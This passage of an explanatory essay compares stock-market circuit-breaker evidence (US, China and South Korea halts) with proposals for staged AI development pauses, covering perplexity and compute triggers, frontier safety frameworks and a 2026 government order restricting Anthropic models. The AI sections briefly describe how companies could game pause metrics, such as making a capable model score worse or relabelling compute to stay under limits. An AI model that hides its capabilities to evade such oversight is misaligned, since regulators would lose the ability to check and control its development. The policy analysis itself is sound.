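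*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a study by Li and Yao, used a method called difference-in-differences to try to account for changes that would have happened anyway. The method compares the change in a group affected by some event with the change in an unaffected group. If spreads rose by four cents in the first group and one cent in the second, the estimated effect is three cents.

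Li and Yao found that volatility and quoted spreads rose immediately after trading resumed. Trading volume also rose, and the halts especially supported buying of the stocks that had fallen most. They concluded that the halts worsened trading conditions at first but helped stabilize the market.

The extra buying is probably the best evidence that halts do what Greenwald and Stein hoped. But no US stock was exempt from the halts, so any comparison group has to come from another time or another market. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the halts.

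Single-stock pauses allow a closer comparison, because some stocks come close to pausing but don't. Moise (2023), in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, studied limit up-limit down pauses from January through April 2020, excluding the market-wide halts. Moise compared securities that paused with others whose quotes reached or passed the edge of their price band without triggering a pause.

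Effective spreads were wider for the securities that paused. The estimated difference was about six times as large for smaller stocks as for large stocks and heavily traded funds. The pauses might have widened the spreads, but a stock usually pauses because its price has been stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, and stocks that recovered sooner were probably in better condition to begin with.

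Prices usually reversed after a limit up-limit down pause. They did so in 76 percent of 311 cases among large stocks and heavily traded funds, and in 79 percent of 2,539 cases among smaller stocks. Moise read these reversals as a sign that a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers had moved prices. If news had caused the moves, prices should have kept going in the same direction.

That supports the idea that prices in a crisis can go wrong because too few people are willing to trade. It doesn't show that the five-minute stop brought those people back, since they might have returned in that time anyway.

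Moise also found that SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had bigger price jumps on days when more of the index's stocks were paused, even after allowing for how volatile investors expected the market to be. The fund is hard to price while some of its stocks are paused, and a market-wide halt avoids that problem by stopping the fund and its stocks together. But sharp market swings could also have caused both the jumps and the pauses.

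### Why there is no market to compare with

A market-wide halt works by stopping trading everywhere at once. A medical researcher can give a drug to half the patients, but if regulators halted only half the stocks, sellers would turn to the other half. The coordination that regulators sought after 1987 therefore removed the obvious comparison group for measuring a halt's effect.

*Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, notes that a circuit breaker may affect prices even when nothing triggers it, so ordinary days under the rule may not be a clean baseline for comparison. The review also described halts as too rare to test reliably, though it was written before the four halts of March 2020.

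During the crash of October 1987, countries with strict circuit breakers, such as France, Switzerland and Israel, had some of the largest cumulative losses, according to *Critical Market Crashes*. But those countries also differed from others in what their companies did, how expensive their stocks were and who owned them, so their rules may have had little to do with the size of the losses.

*Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993), a study of one small market in the same crash, is more informative. It found that halts reduced the initial loss and the surplus of sell orders at the next day's opening, but had no effect on prices in the longer run. This is roughly what the SEC has said it wants from a halt. However, the market studied collected orders before trading and published the imbalance an hour in advance, so it was not much like the US market of 2020.

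In March 2020, central banks were also trying to calm investors. On March 12, a few hours after that day's halt, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered up to $1.5 trillion in short-term loans to securities dealers. On Sunday, March 15, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate to nearly zero and promised to buy at least $700 billion of bonds. The next morning, stocks fell 7 percent within a second of the open. On March 17, the Federal Reserve announced two more lending programs.

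These measures matter more for claims about the days after a halt than for studies of the minutes around it. If the market was calmer on a Friday than on the Monday before, the cause might have been the halts, the loans, or the extra time investors had to absorb the news. Four halts within eight trading days are too few to separate these causes, especially since the earlier halts and loans had already affected the market when the later halts occurred.

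### Triggers based on disorder

Hui Chen, who helped develop the two-investor model, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached 7 percent in March 2020. He thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. In his view, regulators should look for more direct evidence that trading has become disorderly rather than rely on the price level alone.

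In the model in *Price dynamics with circuit breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2024), a price trigger draws prices toward it and makes them more volatile before they reach it. These side effects are smaller in the model when trading halts at a set level of volatility instead.

Low liquidity could also trigger a halt. *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a halt in a single stock that begins when an order pushes liquidity below a fixed minimum. Because the model links liquidity and volatility, the minimum also limits volatility.

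The economist Ananth Madhavan had a similar idea in 1992. According to Sifat and Mohamad, he suggested linking the trigger to recent trading volume and spreads, and switching the market to periodic auctions rather than stopping it completely. Auctions would keep producing prices even if market makers refused to trade, and those prices would make it easier to restart normal trading. Sifat and Mohamad thought CME's present safeguards for futures resembled his proposal.

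A measure of disorder would have suited some past crises better than a price trigger. It would have shown an emergency on October 20, 1987, when the Dow was only slightly down, but might well have shown none on October 27, 1997. A liquidity trigger might also have left the market open on March 18, 2020, because the number of shares on offer was still near normal shortly before the halt.

Such triggers would have their own problems. Trading is often volatile at the open, so the limits would need to change with the time of day. Market makers decide how many shares they offer, so a few large firms could cause a halt by withdrawing. If they expected a halt, they might withdraw sooner, and the trigger would then have a magnet effect on liquidity instead of prices. Keeping the limit secret might prevent that, but investors could no longer work out in advance when the market would stop.

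A simpler change would be to keep the price trigger but set it according to the market's normal volatility. Chen recommended this and said that China should have set a wider threshold than the United States because its market was more volatile. South Korea's 8 percent trigger would have been well suited to such an adjustment in 2026.

It is harder to decide how often to adjust the trigger. A 7 percent fall was ten times the S&P 500's average daily move in the first three weeks of February 2020, but only about twice the 3.3 percent average of the first week of March. A rule that set the trigger at ten times the recent average would have raised it to 33 percent by March 9, well beyond the 20 percent of Level 3, and trading would not have halted that month. An adjustment based on several years of prices would have left the trigger close to 7 percent.

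## What the tiers did across these cases

Regulators designing a market-wide circuit breaker choose how far the index must fall to trigger the first tier, how much further it must fall to trigger the next, and what that next tier does. The table compares four rules on these choices.

| Rule | First two triggers | Gap, in percentage points | What the second tier did | First-tier halts | Led on to the second tier |
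|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997 | 4.5 and 7.1 percent | 2.6 | One-hour halt, which closed the market because it began at 3:30 p.m. | 1 | 1 |
| China, 2016 | 5 and 7 percent | 2 | Closed the market for the day | 2 | 2 |
| United States, 2020 | 7 and 13 percent | 6 | 15-minute halt | 4 | 0 |
| South Korea, 2026 | 8 and 15 percent | 7 | 20-minute halt | 11 | 0 |

Every first halt led to a second when the triggers were two or three percentage points apart and the second tier closed the market. When the triggers were six or seven points apart and the second tier was another short halt, none of the fifteen first halts led to a second.

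These cases could suggest that markets fall through closely spaced tiers that end in a closure, and stop short of widely spaced ones. Similarly, according to the MWCB Working Group, the industry consensus about 1997 was that the low triggers, the short distance between them and the threat of an early close may all have added to the selling after the first halt.

### How much the counts can prove

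At first sight, the pattern looks too strong to be luck. If the three second-tier halts had been distributed at random among the 18 first-tier halts, the chance of all three falling under the two rules with close triggers would be 1 in 816.

But the 18 halts are not independent. China's two came in the same week, and the four US halts of 2020 came within eight trading days during the same crisis. Halts under the same rule also share the same investors and other regulations. If each rule counts as a single case, there are four cases, and two of them had a second-tier halt. Those two are also the ones with close triggers, which would happen by chance 1 time in 6. The shocks also differed, and included a currency crisis in Asia, a pandemic and a slump in chip stocks.

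Even if the pattern is real, it would not show which feature of the rules caused it. In these cases, closely spaced triggers, a low first trigger and a market closure at the second trigger always came together. To separate the effect of spacing from that of closure, researchers would need a market with close triggers and a short second halt, or one with wide triggers and a closure at the second.

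The United States briefly had something like the first combination. An interim rule in early 1998 kept the triggers at 350 and 550 points but allowed the market to reopen the same day if a 550-point fall came before 3:00 p.m. The rule lasted until mid-April and never halted trading.

### What a narrower gap would have done in 2020

Prices from March 2020 allow a rough test of the spacing between tiers alone. If the United States had copied China's two-point gap, its second tier would have closed the market after a 9 percent fall at any time of day. The S&P 500's lows on the four halt days were 8.01, 9.58, 12.18 and 9.83 percent below the previous close, so the market would have closed early on three of the four days if prices had taken the same path. With the 1997 gap of 2.6 points, it would have closed early on two. The 9.58 percent low on March 12 would have fallen short of the threshold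 by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

Much of the contrast in the table may therefore arise because a wide gap between tiers makes second halts rarer, even if it has no effect on how traders behave. An index that has already lost 7 percent in a frightened market will often lose another two points, even if nobody is rushing to sell before a closure. The exercise probably understates how many closures a closing tier at 9 percent would have caused, since the tier itself might have made sellers hurry.

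South Korea looks somewhat different, since a much narrower gap there might have made no difference on most of the halt days examined here. A two-point gap would have put the second trigger at 10 percent. The KOSPI passed that level on March 4, when it closed 12.06 percent down, and it fell about 10 percent on June 23. On six other halt days, news reports gave no later price that was 10 percent down or more, though the index may have dipped lower between the reported prices. On November 6 the KOSPI dropped into the 4,900s, at most 9 percent down, and closed 6.02 percent down, according to Yoon (2026), in *'검은 금요일' 5000선 간신히 지킨 코스피⋯외국인 2.8조 '팔자'*. The actual second trigger that day was about 4,576.

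### Triggers measured in typical daily moves

A 7 percent fall is extraordinary in a calm market and much less so in a turbulent one. Traders usually state volatility as a yearly percentage, the standard deviation of price changes over a year. If each day's change is roughly independent of the last, the variances add up, and a year of 252 trading days gives

typical daily move = yearly volatility / √252

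A typical daily move in the market is about the yearly volatility divided by 15.9, the square root of the 252 trading days in a year. At a yearly volatility of 16 percent, a typical daily move is about 1 percent, so a 7 percent fall is about seven times the typical move. At 80 percent, a typical move is about 5 percent, and the same fall is only about 1.4 times the typical move.

The VIX, an index calculated from S&P 500 option prices, shows the volatility traders expect over the next 30 days, stated as a yearly rate. A reading of 16 is normal for a calm market. In mid-March 2020 the index rose to just above 80. The table gives each US trigger as a number of typical daily moves.

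| Tier | Fall | At 16 percent volatility | At 40 percent | At 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7 percent | 6.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Level 2 | 13 percent | 12.9 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Level 3 | 20 percent | 19.8 | 7.9 | 4.0 |

When volatility is 80 percent, a 20 percent fall, which closes the market for the day, is less unusual than a 7 percent fall in a calm market.

Actual price moves offer a check on the VIX, which is only a forecast. In early February 2020, the S&P 500's average daily move was 0.7 percent. If daily changes follow a bell curve, their average size is about four-fifths of the standard deviation, so this corresponds to a yearly volatility of about 14 percent, close to the calm case in the table.

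Mid-March was even more volatile than the VIX implied. From March 12 to March 18, the S&P 500 closed down 9.5 percent, up 9.3, down 12, up 6 and down 5.2. The average move was 8.4 percent, about twice what a volatility of 80 percent would suggest. A 7 percent fall was smaller than the average daily move over those five days, though they are a biased sample because they were picked from the worst of the crisis.

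These multiples don't give reliable odds. On a bell curve, a fall of seven standard deviations would come less than once in a billion years. The Working Group counted 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 fell at least 7 percent below its previous close, including the four halt days of March 2020. Volatility changes over time, and very large falls tend to come when it is already high.

The gap between two triggers, measured in typical daily moves, also shrinks when volatility rises. Six percentage points equal six typical daily moves in a calm market, but only 1.2 at a volatility of 80 percent. In 1997, the Dow had been down more than 2.4 percent at some point on only six days before October 27, which suggests a typical daily move of roughly 1 percent. By that estimate, the 1997 gap was about 2.6 typical moves, about twice the gap in March 2020, yet the market crossed it in 24 minutes of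 trading.

This is a reason to doubt that spacing alone explains the pattern, and it makes it more likely that the threat of closure played a part. The evidence is not strong, because volatility had surely jumped by that afternoon, and the 1997 gap would look much narrower if measured against that day's trading.

South Korea's 8 percent trigger must have been only a few times the size of a typical market move in 2026, because the sidecar, which requires a 5 percent move in futures, had gone off 37 times by mid-July. Large falls continued after the last halt. The KOSPI lost 5 percent on December 4, following a news report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026).

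In Vereckey's article, Hui Chen advises setting triggers according to a market's normal volatility, which is a good argument against copying another country's percentages. But anyone designing a halt rule has reason to consider both how much investors have lost, which a percentage measures, and how surprising the loss is, which a multiple of the market's typical moves measures.

### What several tiers achieve

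The same percentage drop is not equally serious in every market, so any trigger will sometimes halt trading needlessly. Comparing tiers with three simpler rules shows that tiers limit the harm from needless halts.

A rule that closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall would have stopped trading for about 22 of the 26 regular trading hours on the four halt days of March 2020, whereas the actual halts lasted one hour in total. If the only tier had been a closure at 20 percent, trading would not have stopped at all, and regulators would have learned nothing about how their rule worked. A rule with only a 15-minute halt at 7 percent would have produced the same four halts, but it could not have stopped trading again that day if the market had kept falling.

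South Korea and China show the same difference in lost trading time. South Korea's eleven halts interrupted continuous trading for about five and a half hours over eight months, including the ten minutes of single-price matching after each halt. China lost about as much trading time in two days under its rule.

A first tier that causes little disruption can also be used often enough to reveal its faults. The March 2020 halts showed that futures stopped a minute late and that their overnight price limit was too tight, and CME widened the limit that October. Some lessons, such as the one about futures restarting early, also apply to Level 2, which halts and reopens the market in the same way as Level 1. If the rule's only step had been a closure, regulators would have had to close the market repeatedly to learn this much.

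Each short halt also ended automatically after 15 or 20 minutes. Nobody had to declare the danger over, and a mistaken halt lasted no longer than that.

Tiers create their own danger because, after the first halt, everyone knows that a harsher one may follow. This happened in 1997, when it was too late in the afternoon for a second halt to end before the close. With only the first tier, trading would have continued until 4:00 p.m.

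So a mild first step is useful only if it leaves enough room, in both price and time, before the drastic one. The present US rule leaves far more room than the 1997 rule did and adds a second short halt in between.

### The tiers that nobody has used

Levels 2 and 3 have never halted trading, and neither have South Korea's two upper tiers. South Korea's 8 percent trigger is the deepest reached under any of these four rules, so the record covers only first-tier halts and a few early closures after falls of about 7 percent. The SEC staff wrote that the 1997 decline was too small to offer "a true test" of how circuit breakers would work in a worse one, and every halt since has followed a similar decline.

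The Working Group concluded that the 13 percent trigger (Level 2) had no magnet effect, because the S&P 500 never reached it in March 2020. But the index came closest on March 16, probably after 3:25 p.m., when Level 2 no longer applied and traders had no reason to rush to sell before a halt. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent trigger (Level 3) because it had no data.

Level 3 would also combine a wide gap with a closure, which none of the cases compared here did. After a Level 2 halt, the next step would close the market, much as it did after a 5 percent fall in China, but the index would have seven points left to fall instead of two. At the volatility of mid-March 2020, seven points is less than a day and a half of typical movement, and a market that had already lost 13 percent might be even more volatile. Sellers might well start to hurry long before the index was down 20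 percent.

Industry drills cover only part of how the tiers work. The yearly tests for important trading firms simulate Levels 1 and 2. In 2021 the exchanges saw no need to repeat their 2020 test of the morning after a Level 3 closure, because the opening procedure was now the same as on any other morning. That is reasonable for the computer systems, but a drill cannot show how many people would try to sell when the market was down 15 percent if they expected it to close at 20.

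## What market tiers suggest for staged AI pauses

A staged AI pause would tighten limits on AI development in steps, like the tiers of a market-wide circuit breaker. Researchers and AI companies have proposed parts of such a plan, but no company or government has yet adopted one with all the features of the US halt rule, including a public measure, fixed triggers, a set response to each trigger and a known restart.

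### Proposals with rising limits

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) borrows openly from stock markets. It describes a controlled economy in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, trade with one another. Automated circuit breakers would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group of agents taking over a resource. Mild measures would come first, such as charging more for each transaction or limiting how often certain agents can send requests. The strongest measure would pause all non-essential agent activity, which could resume once somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. (AI researchers also use the name "circuit breakers" for a training method that has nothing to do with markets.)

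This plan resembles a market halt because it interrupts activity that could escalate quickly. But it applies to AI agents already in use, and would not stop a company from training a more capable model.

Plans to limit development itself often set their triggers in compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several. Under a proposal by Bilge, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop one above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would reserve models above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium. Cass-Beggs and others describe their levels in words, as "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk, and would ban development past the upper level until adequate safety mechanisms existed.

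Governments have set much milder requirements at similar levels of training compute. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Bilge's ban would start at a quarter of the US threshold.

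In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed limits on AI training based mainly on how well a model predicts text, rather than on compute. Under the plan, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, AI companies would agree on a first limit and on a concrete advance in monitoring AI behavior that they must achieve before crossing it. Further limits would follow. Pachocki had already called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules that September, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

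In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued that AI capabilities should improve slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for legislation. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks, to January. Like trading halts, these delays have a minimum or fixed length, but they have no tiers, because the wait is the same however dangerous the new model turns out to be.

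The leading companies also have written safety rules of their own. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind follows a Frontier Safety Framework. All three set capability levels at which a model needs stronger security and tighter controls on its release, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company therefore usually adds safeguards and continues development.

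*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a clause that requires a company to stop development if a model passes a "Critical" level of capability. The company can restart once it has specified the safeguards for that level, without proving that they work. The clause also takes effect only after a model has passed the Critical level, so the dangerous model may already exist.

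### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has already forced advanced AI models out of use once, without any tiers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut the models down worldwide because it had no way to check the nationality of so many users. A Lawfare article that month described the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

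Nobody could have predicted the June 12 directive by watching a number. Shortly before it, President Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing of AI models, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted. Two think tanks from opposite sides of US politics reached similar conclusions about the directive. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called it a form of mandatory preclearance, with less process than the voluntary scheme it replaced. The Center for American Progress saw an emerging system of de facto licensing.

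The restart was improvised too. About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that safeguards were now adequate for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The letter also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use the model, which suggests the order had locked some of them out. Both models were available again 19 days after the order, on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

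When a Level 1 circuit breaker halts the stock market, traders know which index fell, how far it fell and when trading will resume. Anthropic's customers had no such information in June. The order also applied to a single company, so customers could turn to its competitors. A published rule would have fixed much of this, although it might not have covered the concern that prompted the order. Governments will probably want an emergency power as well as tiers, and a published rule for foreseeable cases would let them use it less often.

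### Looking for a reference value

The S&P 500 works well as a trigger for trading halts because it is public, its meaning stays the same from day to day, and an outside company calculates it. No measure of AI progress has all three qualities.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks something close to AI speeding up its own improvement, which many people fear. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. But OpenAI maintains that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

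OpenAI produces these estimates from its own tasks. The result also depends heavily on which tasks people give the agents, so a company could cross a trigger, or stay below it, by changing the mix. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If three-quarters of a company's tasks were monitoring and the rest were this kind of coding, the overall success rate would be about 66 percent. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 39 percent.

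A share makes an awkward reference value for another reason. It doubled from 23 to 46 percent and could double again to 92, but after that it has almost no room to rise. Research speed has no such ceiling. Suppose that agents do a share *p* of the work in no time, while people do the rest at their old pace. Then

research speed = 1 / (1 − *p*)

with the old speed counted as 1. At a share of 50 percent, research goes twice as fast. At 75 percent it goes four times as fast, and at 87.5 percent eight times. The last few percentage points matter most, so triggers based on the share would have to bunch up near the top, where small errors in measurement would matter most too. The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the agents' work, and any extra experiments that agents make possible.

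Pachocki's preferred measure comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives a probability *q* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *q*. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a long test text, and it is lower for better models. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average.

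The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, released in 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 on a private sample of OpenAI's own code. That is a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further big changes in ability between losses of about 0.70 and 0.68.

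*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's results for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If a rule had set tiers at 2, 4 and 8 times the earlier pace, OpenAI would have passed the first two at once and nearly reached the third.

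Another measure would have given a very different answer. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024, just short of a trigger at twice the normal pace. The index's curve did not bend in 2026 as the loss curve did, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One hypothesis from METR researchers is that the two measures diverged because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

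It's also unclear which pace to call normal. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argued that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the slow years make the recent pace look more extraordinary than it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also cited the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend might be an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thought possible but unlikely.

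Loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model, o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. A market-wide circuit breaker would have a similar weakness if its index left out half the stocks.

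Companies can't easily compare their models' losses either. Davidmanheim explained that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. The model that treats the word as one token has a loss per token of 1.2, while the model that splits it into two averages 0.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion. But each company also tests on its own code, so their scores still wouldn't be comparable.

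Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought that a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set. The set would have to stay secret, because a model that had trained on the text would predict it too well. The third party could therefore calculate perplexity for every company, but the public could not check the results as they can check the S&P 500.

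Companies could also make a capable model look worse than it is. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expected auditors to catch such a crude trick and worried more about subtle ones, such as changing what the model learns to predict.

Epoch AI's index avoids some of these problems because outsiders calculate it and the results are public. But its scores are estimates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a plausible range from about 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could be sure whether it had passed a trigger set at 155. Different tests can also show different trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration in one of four measures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the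 abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A staged pause would probably need several measures, and Pachocki's plan allows for "other measurements" besides perplexity. The designers would have to decide how many measures must reach their triggers before a tier takes effect. If one is enough, a single faulty test could cause a needless pause, but if all must reach them, a company could avoid a pause by keeping one measure short of its trigger.

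### An illustration with three tiers

The spacing of the tiers matters as much as the measure used to trigger them. In markets, no first halt was followed by a second when the triggers were at least six percentage points apart, though the record is too short to prove that the gap was the reason. For AI pauses, the important gap is the time between one trigger and the next.

Suppose we can reliably measure a company's research speed, which starts at 1, the pace of its researchers without AI. The tiers take effect at speeds of 2, 4 and 8. These numbers are invented. In one case, speed doubles every six months. In the other, the first doubling takes six months and each later doubling takes half as long as the last.

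| Trigger | Reached if doubling time is constant | Time until next trigger | Reached if doubling time halves | Time until next trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal speed | Month 6 | 6 months | Month 6 | 3 months |
| 4 times | Month 12 | 6 months | Month 9 | 1.5 months |
| 8 times | Month 18 | | Month 10.5 | |

The two cases look identical until the first trigger, so regulators who had seen only one doubling could not tell which they were in.

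The difference depends on whether progress gets harder. If speed grows smoothly from *s* to 2*s* over a doubling time *D*, the amount of research done along the way is

research done = *s* × *D* / ln 2

in months of work at normal speed. The first doubling takes 1 × 6 / 0.693, or about 8.7 months of normal work. In the halving case every later doubling also takes 8.7, because the speed at its start is twice as high and the time is half as long. In the constant case each doubling takes twice as much work as the last: 8.7, then 17.3, then 34.6. So the gaps between triggers stay the same only if each doubling is twice as hard as the one before.

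Doubling times in AI have shortened before. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR had estimated that the length of task AI models could complete doubled every seven months, and later estimated about 3.5 months for recent models. This is only one halving of a doubling time, and for a different quantity, so it doesn't show that further halvings will follow.

Suppose a safety review takes two months, and research continues while it runs. In the constant case, a review that began at 4 times normal speed would end well before the next trigger. In the halving case, the company would reach 8 times normal speed two weeks before the review ended. A quarterly measurement could miss the entire rise from 4 to 8 times normal speed. To be safe in both cases, the review would have to start at an earlier trigger, or the limit at each tier would have to keep speed from rising until the review ended.

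Pachocki's range of 0.70 to 0.68 has the same problem. OpenAI would have needed about 11 months to cross it at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but would need less than seven weeks at the pace since February 2026. Two limits placed at either end of that range would be comfortably spaced if the slower pace continued, but almost useless if the faster one did.

In the same illustration, suppose the pause covers training but not research. The company stops training new models for three months, but its researchers keep looking for better methods at twice the normal speed. They do six months' worth of normal research, and the company applies all of it when the pause ends.

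| | Speed when the pause ends | Speed by then without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Halving doubling time | 3.4 | 4 |

When the pause ends, the company returns almost to where it would have been without it. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up of unused progress an overhang, and would also limit research on training methods. They still favored a cap without limits on research, since the pause would at least delay more capable models. In the illustration, safety researchers would gain three months before dealing with a faster company, but would then face a sudden jump in capability.

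### Keeping the triggers up to date

Fixed triggers go out of date, as the first US ones did when the Dow rose. A compute trigger would go out of date in two ways. The compute used to train top models grew about 1.5 billion times in 14 years, or about 4.5 times a year, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). At that rate, training runs would reach a threshold set at ten times the largest existing run in about 18 months. Better methods also let companies get the same ability from less compute, so a dangerous model could eventually be trained without reaching the threshold.

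AI regulators could schedule regular updates to their pause thresholds, much as exchanges now recalculate their triggers every day, so that an old threshold does not stay in force merely because nobody acted.

Regulators could revise the amount of compute that signals a given ability, but they should not raise the level of ability they tolerate merely because it has become common. Raising a market trigger when prices swing more makes some sense, because traders are then used to larger swings. But a model that can help somebody build a biological weapon is no safer because several competitors have similar models.

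### A first tier cheap enough to use

Exchanges learned a good deal from the short Level 1 halts of March 2020 because a mistaken halt did so little harm. AI pauses have set companies back more. When OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that it did so "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief. If every trigger led to a pause like that, companies would resist low triggers, and people would have few chances to find flaws in the rule.

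Anthropic's 14-day wait is closer to a Level 1 halt. It does not affect customers or most research, and it can happen with every new model. But it would not slow a company that normally needs two weeks to prepare a model for its own researchers.

A gentler first step could also limit part of a company's work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose cutting the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share drops from 66 to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. Regulators could make the cut in stages, starting with a modest one at the first trigger. The plan requires each company to log all its computing work, and auditors to check that nobody has relabeled it.

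The labels would be hard to settle. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors counting some harmless work as capabilities research over letting real capabilities research go uncounted. That makes sense for a rule that companies will try to get around, but it makes the first tier more burdensome, since some safety work might count against the limit too.

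### Covering every route

US stocks, options and futures halt together so that sellers cannot move to whichever market stays open. AI companies also have several ways to make a model more capable, and a limit on one would shift effort to the others. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument against relying on pretraining loss. He noted that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, which he warned companies would scale up if a limit covered only pretraining. The Rupture Brief reported that he thought this "may be a more dangerous path".

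So a staged pause would have to cover both stages of training and every company near the frontier. The market comparison is less useful for the second requirement. US exchanges all answer to federal regulators, and each can stop trading in its stocks by sending a message, but no authority has that power over AI companies in different countries.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes what wide coverage might require. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and track chip production so that new chips went only there. They would also restrict research that could undermine the limits, such as work on spreading training across many sites. These measures are far more intrusive than the market rule. Governments would have to start building such a system long before AI development reached a trigger, because they could not move and register the world's chips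 in the weeks between two tiers.

In 1997, most US stock and options exchanges addressed the fear of acting alone by making their proposals for new triggers conditional on the others adopting the same change. AI companies could make similar conditional promises. There is some interest, since Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favorably to Amodei's first essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). But a conditional promise has no effect until the last necessary company signs, and a company that expects to gain from the others' restraint can put off signing.

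### Practicing a pause

US exchanges discovered in 2019, while preparing a drill, that they planned to reopen in different ways after a Level 3 closure. A drill by Commerce Department officials and Anthropic could just as easily have shown that the June 2026 order was faulty, because cutting off foreign users meant cutting off everyone.

To rehearse a staged pause, a company could stop one training run on an agreed date, save its state, and let auditors confirm that the chips had not switched to similar work. It could then restart the run and measure how much time it had lost. A small run would do, so the drill need not be expensive. It would test the audit and the process of stopping and restarting, but not whether a company would obey when stopping meant losing its lead.

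### How a pause would end

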